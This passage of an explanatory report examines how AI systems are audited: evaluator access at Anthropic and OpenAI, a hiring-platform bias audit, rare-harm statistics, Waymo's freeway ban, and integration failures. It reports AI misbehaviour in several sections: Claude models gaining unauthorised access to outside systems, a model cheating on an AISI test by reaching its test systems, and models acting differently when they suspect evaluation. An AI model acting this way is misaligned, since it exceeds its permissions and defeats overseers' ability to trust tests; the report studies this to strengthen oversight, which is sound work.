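| Regulator | Can compel an unwilling company to provide evidence | May lack staff or technical knowledge |
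| Outside researchers | Do not need the company's approval | Often see only the public product |

Large companies in other industries already have internal audit departments, which report to the board rather than to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same for the developers of the most capable models. The department could check the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and how the company makes decisions. Checks on models provide the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they also cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date the fastest.

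Yearly audits would be too infrequent for the models. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so a company could make three major releases before the next audit. Rules on who can stop a release change less often and need checking less often, so the proposal uses different schedules for different subjects. It also favours an internal audit chief who brings in outside specialists, partly because the company can then give each person only the access they need.

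Internal auditors are well placed to find monitoring alarms that nobody responded to. But they can't give the public much assurance if their reports go only to the board, and their careers may depend on the company they criticise. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance about how they manage the most serious risks, but they can decide how to organise the work.

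An outside firm has more freedom to publish but may fear losing its client. X replaced an auditor that had reached negative conclusions with one that withheld them. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditors and the companies they audit, an independent body to oversee auditors, and new ways of paying auditors. For example, companies could pay into a common fund and let a regulator assign the auditor.

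Regulators do not depend on the company's goodwill. The EU's AI Office, for instance, can demand access and appoint its own experts. But legal power does not guarantee a thorough check, as New York City's weak enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools showed.

Outside researchers produced some of the strongest evidence about Epic's sepsis models and OpenAI's agents. They had records that the providers did not control: hospitals' own patient data for the sepsis models and a wiki's edit history for the agents. Without such records, researchers usually have to work with public products and documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for people who test systems in good faith.

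### METR's access to Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR have less access and narrower rights to publish.

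Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

Three weeks later, METR published its first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

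Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasoning themselves, but the access still revealed how much a public statement had left out, even though the statement was not false. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI made its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a factor above two as plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

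An auditor can also reject a company's argument with access to documents alone. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the non-public evidence, which included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. An auditor can find a gap in an argument this way, but needs more access to check the company's underlying figures.

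METR's independence is disputed. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

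Gyges's best point is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank cannot send its supervisors away. METR could embarrass Anthropic by publicising a withdrawal, but that is a weaker safeguard than a legal right to stay. This weakness matters more when a report is heavily redacted, because readers then have to rely on METR's judgement.

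### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. The agreements that OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November are narrower:

| Evaluator | Scope | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two reports, subject to redactions |
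| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), with a further test of its monitoring planned | Findings, subject to redactions |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating; six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

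Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, which OpenAI has turned into claims that Apollo can test. One claim is that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's controls while OpenAI's staff were using the models. This claim is a good basis for an audit because a single clear counterexample would disprove it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators organise their work around such claims.

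Publishing is harder when the evidence comes from conversations. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

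In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any further requests for access, but Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

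Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing, as Mowshowitz suggests, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. This help may well make the models safer, but someone else should judge whether Goodfire's fixes work.

OpenAI can request delays as well as redactions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but harder to defend when a system is giving customers wrong answers.

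Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

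### What these arrangements leave out

The work at both companies mostly concerns dangerous behaviour and how the companies control it. It could reveal a system doing more than it should, such as an agent acting beyond its authority, and whether the provider's monitoring would catch this. It is much less likely to reveal a system doing its intended job badly. None of the published scopes covers how often a chatbot reverses a finding when it summarises a radiology report, or whether answers have become worse since last month. An evaluator with full access might have noticed the routing fault that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, but only if they had been checking the quality of the service.

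*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends a similar initial focus on the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions for those agents, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter, which Transluce's six-week pilot does not provide.

This focus makes sense because customers cannot see what a company does with an unreleased model, whereas a hospital can check the summaries it receives. But a deployer cannot always tell what caused a system's results by measuring them, as an audit of a public employment agency showed.

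### An employment agency that could not explain its results

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, helps employers find staff. Its analysts turn each vacancy into search terms and filters, search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the profiles it returns. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) reports an audit of the whole process, from the employer's request to the handover of the shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between September 2017 and September 2022.

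Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An audit that stopped there would have found nothing wrong. The shortlists were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
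| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The ratios for mid-salary and full-time jobs fall below 0.8, the US rule-of-thumb threshold for a possible problem. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

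These gaps do not prove discrimination, because the data did not include qualifications or work experience. Gender was also missing from 24% of records. One person can appear in many pairings, so the significance tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. The gap between men and women shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate roughly halved. The results end in 2022, so they do not show how the agency treats candidates now.

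The most important question was what caused the gaps, and the audit could not answer it. TalentClue told neither the agency nor the auditor how it matches and ranks candidates or whether it had tested for bias, so Galdón-Clavell could not separate the platform's effect from the effects of the analysts' choices or differences among the candidates. The agency needs to know the cause because it could retrain its analysts but would have to ask TalentClue to change the ranking.

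Besides the vendor's secrecy, gaps in Barcelona Activa's own records limited the audit. TalentClue let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of which filters they used, what they searched for, why they rejected people or which profiles the platform left out. With better records, auditors could have answered some of their questions without access to TalentClue's code. If the vendor had allowed it, the agency could also have tested the platform separately from the analysts by searching a set of invented profiles that differed only in sex.

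Deployers have the most bargaining power before they sign a contract, when they could ask for exportable search logs, test results for different groups, notice of changes to the ranking, and permission to run their own tests. The agency would also need feedback from employers. It did not systematically collect any, so no auditor could tell whether the shortlisted people were good at their jobs. That question was outside the audit's scope because its funding was restricted to bias and fairness.

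### Confidentiality, security and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Competitors could use a leaked training method, attackers could use a stolen model, and an auditor's laptop is one more place to steal them from. Gomez and colleagues accept that access to technical information improves an audit but increases the security risk. They suggest secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access for different auditors.

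METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and firms that test their security. Confidentiality alone is therefore a weak reason to refuse all access, though a leaked AI model could do more harm than leaked accounts.

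An auditor who works at the company's offices on its equipment is less likely to leak information. This arrangement could also let the company see which files the auditor opens, so the auditor should be able to discuss preliminary findings elsewhere. If the company refuses access even under these conditions, the auditor can narrow the audit's conclusion.

Cost is a stronger objection for small providers. The maker of the collapsed-lung tool probably could not host six evaluators for four months, and it would gain little from doing so. In the specimen audit, the auditor found all the main problems using the hospital's images, logs and diagnoses. The auditor might later need access to the model's internals to find out why it does worse on images from portable machines, but the hospital could change how its doctors read those images without waiting for the explanation.

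Extra access also helps only if the auditor can use it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. An auditor who has a model's weights but no reliable way to interpret them may learn less about its performance than a nurse who has a list of the patients the model missed.

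## What can such audits not establish?

Better access, faster answers and stronger enforcement would each help auditors establish more, but even an auditor with all three would face limits. For example, a harm may be too rare to appear in the available cases, or it may arise only when several parts that work properly on their own are combined.

### Harms too rare to appear

Suppose an auditor checks n cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%:

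(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs 29,956 cases without a failure, or about 30,000. If one case fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 cases.

The collapsed-lung tool processes 1,000 images a week, so the hospital could collect 30,000 in 30 weeks. But if the harm can only happen to patients who have a collapsed lung, the hospital sees only 20 relevant cases a week and would need about 29 years to collect 30,000.

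These numbers also assume that reviewers notice every failure and that the system stays the same. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the auditor needs 60,000 cases, and may have to start counting again when the system is updated. Even an agent that passes the audit could cause harm, because one that fails just under once in 10,000 tasks and handles a million tasks a month would still fail almost 100 times a month.

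Counting near-misses can reduce the number of cases an auditor needs. Suppose a hospital's appointment agent sometimes selects the wrong patient, and a safety check stops all but one in 50 of these mistakes. If the auditor finds no wrong selections in 3,000 tasks, the rate of wrong selections is probably below 1 in 1,000, which would put the rate of wrong changes to a patient's appointments below 1 in 50,000. Reaching the same conclusion by counting only wrong changes would take 150,000 tasks. However, this method depends on the one-in-50 figure being accurate, and it misses serious failures that happen in other ways.

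Targeted tests help when someone can guess what might cause a failure. For example, if one task in 1,000 involves two patients with the same name, testers could invent 300 such tasks. If the agent handles all 300 correctly, it probably fails on fewer than 1% of such tasks, so shared names probably cause fewer than one failure in 100,000 tasks overall. Random sampling would need 300,000 tasks to show the same thing. The report should list the causes that testers tried, because the result does not apply to causes nobody thought of.

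A provider with complete logs may still miss an incident because its search leaves out some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

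Four incidents in 481 million transcripts would be a misleading failure rate, because Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million (fewer than 2%) that the first stage of the search flagged for possible signs of internet access. Claude might also have missed incidents among those. A provider can measure how often the search misses incidents by planting known ones among the transcripts. If the search finds all 60 planted incidents, it probably misses fewer than 5% of incidents like them.

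### Good averages and Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the US, has reported for years in its regular safety analyses that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

In November 2026, California nevertheless barred the cars from its freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated incidents in work zones and a video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles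 County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

The average and the ban can both be right. Some invented numbers show how:

| | Miles | Failures by driverless cars | Failures by human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near freeway construction | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Everywhere else | 999,000 | 10 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 20 | 100 |

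The driverless cars fail 80% less often overall but ten times as often near construction. They drive so few miles near construction that these failures barely affect the average.

Waymo's injury-crash rate also did not cover entries into closed lanes. The company said that these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have changed the rate. An audit would have had to count such entries as well.

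The best reply is to set a limit for each important condition and restrict the system only where it fails. California did roughly this, since Waymo's cars could still use city streets. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. If the state wanted 95% confidence that the cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a failure. It could stage many of these on a test track, though staged closures may be tidier than real ones. Separate limits still don't cover conditions that nobody thought to list.

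### When a model suspects a test

Audits depend on a system behaving in tests roughly as it does in use, and there is reason to doubt that some language models do. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

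A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Anthropic tried to measure whether behavior changed by looking inside Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the model's audit transcripts, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). As cheema points out, this does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

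Safety tests can make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.

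A small experiment found an effect in the more worrying direction, with one model behaving better when told it was being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The figures for the earlier Fable 5.1 were 57% and 53%. The added sentence hinted at what the test measured, which may explain why it had more effect than OpenAI's plain statement. The work took a couple of days and the figures come from one task, so they are weak evidence about Fable 5.2 in general.

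An auditor can run the same cases with and without such a hint and report the difference. It is better to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track that difference. But the most serious situations may have no equivalent in ordinary use, and a model may also infer that its real work might be monitored. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* therefore recommends that developers rely less on tests before release and more on staged release, live data, incident handling and repeated authorisation. This would limit the damage if the tests were wrong, though some users would still encounter the problem first.

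Although the collapsed-lung tool cannot detect an audit, the doctors who use it may read unflagged images more carefully in March if they know that an auditor is coming that month. The auditor should include weeks from before the audit was announced.

### When a measure becomes a target

People who know how an auditor will judge them can improve their results without improving the system. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this problem, known as Goodhart's law, with Rao and colleagues. Vadlamani and colleagues give two examples from outside AI. In the 1990s, the maker of CaffeineMark, a speed test for Java software, accused Sun Microsystems of tailoring a product to the test. Volkswagen later sold diesel cars whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests.

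It can also happen without fraud. Suppose the hospital measures waiting time up to the moment a doctor first opens an image and rewards the department for short waits. Doctors might open each flagged image at once, close it and return to it later. The recorded wait could fall from 15 minutes to five even though patients were treated no sooner.

AI agents can pursue a score in unexpected ways. AISI accidentally made one security test impossible to solve, and one model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating, but treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss cases.

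An auditor can make a measure harder to exploit by using new cases each time and keeping some of them secret. The auditor can also pair the target with another measure that would expose the trick. Here, the hospital could record the time until treatment as well as the time until someone opened the image. Outsiders cannot check whether secret cases were fair, but the auditor could publish the cases after retiring them.

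Workshop participants also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data is easiest to find. The hospital's log contains the type of X-ray machine, so an auditor will probably compare machines. If the log does not record whether a patient could lie still, the auditor may not notice that the tool fails on patients who could not. An auditor can find some of these gaps with little effort by asking doctors which patients worry them before looking at the log.

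### Sound parts, faulty whole

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites the crashes as failures of integration, or how the parts of a system and the people responsible for them work together. The manufacturer had changed the control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors.

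The collapsed-lung tool could have a less dramatic version of this problem. Suppose auditors test four steps separately:

| Step | Share of collapsed lungs for which it works |
|---|---|
| The image reaches the tool in time | 98% |
| The tool flags it | 90% |
| The flag appears on the doctor's screen | 97% |
| The doctor opens the image promptly | 95% |

Each figure may look acceptable on its own. The whole process works for 81% of patients if the failures are independent, 80% if they all fall on different patients, and 90% if they overlap as much as possible. If the hospital wants it to work for at least 85%, the four audits could not show whether it does. Someone would have to follow the same patients from the X-ray to the doctor.

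Few people have worked out how to do such audits for AI. In August 2026, Davis and colleagues published a review that began with 4,259 documents and found only 58 about audits that treat integration as central. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. Only 29% covered general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, although companies often build these into other products. About a third covered healthcare, the most common application.

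The review probably understates current work because it searched databases only up to November 2024, covered only documents in English, and left out standards from two major bodies, ISO and IEEE. Counting publications also does not show how many companies audit whole systems privately.

Davis and colleagues take from aviation the useful principle of testing for a fault at the level where it occurs. A test of the language model alone cannot reveal that a hospital's software cuts off the last line of every summary. An end-to-end test can, but it may not show which part is responsible, so the auditor still needs to test the parts separately. An end-to-end test also covers only one installation. Another hospital might display the same summary correctly, or lose service if a supplier withdrew access. Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Claude without warning, which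 disrupted more than 60 accounts.

### Harms that are spread out or slow

Some harms are too small for any one person to notice and hard to detect in an audit of a single employer. Suppose a CV-screening tool lowers older applicants' chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. Among 100,000 older applicants, 1,000 would lose an interview. An auditor would need about 13,500 applicants in each age group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few employers have that many, so a regulator or the tool's provider would have to combine data from several.

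Other harms take years to appear. If radiologists gradually lose skill because they rely on the tool, their performance with it could stay the same. Without a separate test, the hospital would notice the loss only when the tool failed or was switched off. It could test for this each year by asking radiologists to read a set of old images without the tool's flags. But it would struggle to separate the tool's effect from that of staff turnover unless similar hospitals without the tool ran the same test.

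An audit report covering one quarter should not draw conclusions about such effects. At most, it can record a baseline for later auditors, such as the radiologists' current unaided accuracy.

### Models that leave the provider's control

Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers a model has learned, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer receives no logs of this use and usually does not know who the users are. It also cannot recall every copy or stop someone from retraining one. An audit of the developer can therefore cover the model it released, but not how people use it.

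The best substitute is to audit each deployer. This is easier in one respect, because a hospital that runs its own copy controls when the version changes and can keep complete logs. Outside researchers can also test the model without the developer's permission. Before release, the developer can test how easily retraining removes the model's safeguards. None of these checks covers people who secretly use the model to commit fraud, and an auditor cannot estimate how many there are.

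### What NIST's workshops can support

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST describes many of these problems. It sorts the barriers that affect all monitoring into five groups: a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility into systems, the speed of change, weak incentives, and a shortage of money and staff. One participant described waiting months for approval of even low-risk field studies. By then, the provider may have replaced the version the study was meant to examine.

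The researchers started with 23 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts from universities and industry took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers then followed citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted passages from the papers and anonymous, near-verbatim notes of participants' comments.

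This is good evidence that practitioners encounter these barriers, but it does not measure how common or serious each one is. The participants were not a random sample, and people who attend a workshop on monitoring probably care about it more than most. Finding papers by following citations favours those that other researchers already know. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored because they made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, but the workshop questions or the choice of participants could also explain this difference. The report focuses on generative AI, and the workshops took place before the agent incidents of 2026. A survey of randomly chosen deployers, with checks of their records, would better estimate what stops them from monitoring.

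### Detailed logs and privacy

An auditor can learn more from a more detailed log, but the log also reveals more about the people in it. Removing names is not enough to protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details of an agent's activities could help someone identify its user. Logs may also contain personal data that a provider cannot legally share without consent, and some providers have promised business customers not to share those customers' information.

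A hospital can replace names with codes, keep the key elsewhere and have the auditor work on the hospital's computers. It could also keep full details for only a random 1% of cases. If an agent handles a million tasks a month, that leaves 10,000 detailed records, and finding no failures in them would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 3,300. The hospital could add every case that triggered an alarm, though this would not help with failures that triggered none. It has to decide which harms justify keeping more personal data, and the audit report should state what the auditor could not determine from the remaining records.

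### Cost

In the specimen audit of the collapsed-lung tool, two radiologists read all 13,000 images. If each reading took two minutes, the work took about 870 hours. They could have read the 837 flagged images and a random fifth of the others in about 220 hours. If that sample had included 12 of the 60 missed cases, as expected, they would have correctly estimated a sensitivity of 77%, but with an interval from about 65% to 86%. Because that interval includes 85%, the hospital could not have been confident that the tool had fallen below its 85% minimum. The extra 650 hours of reading narrowed the interval to 71% to 82%, which is entirely below the minimum.

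A small hospital may not have those hours. It could start with the sample that takes less time and do a full reading only if the result is close to the limit or its monitoring raises an alarm. Several hospitals could also share the work. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that long tasks by AI agents need especially large resources. If reading old images for an audit delayed new readings, the audit could harm patients, so the hospital should compare the value of a narrower interval with what its radiologists would otherwise do.
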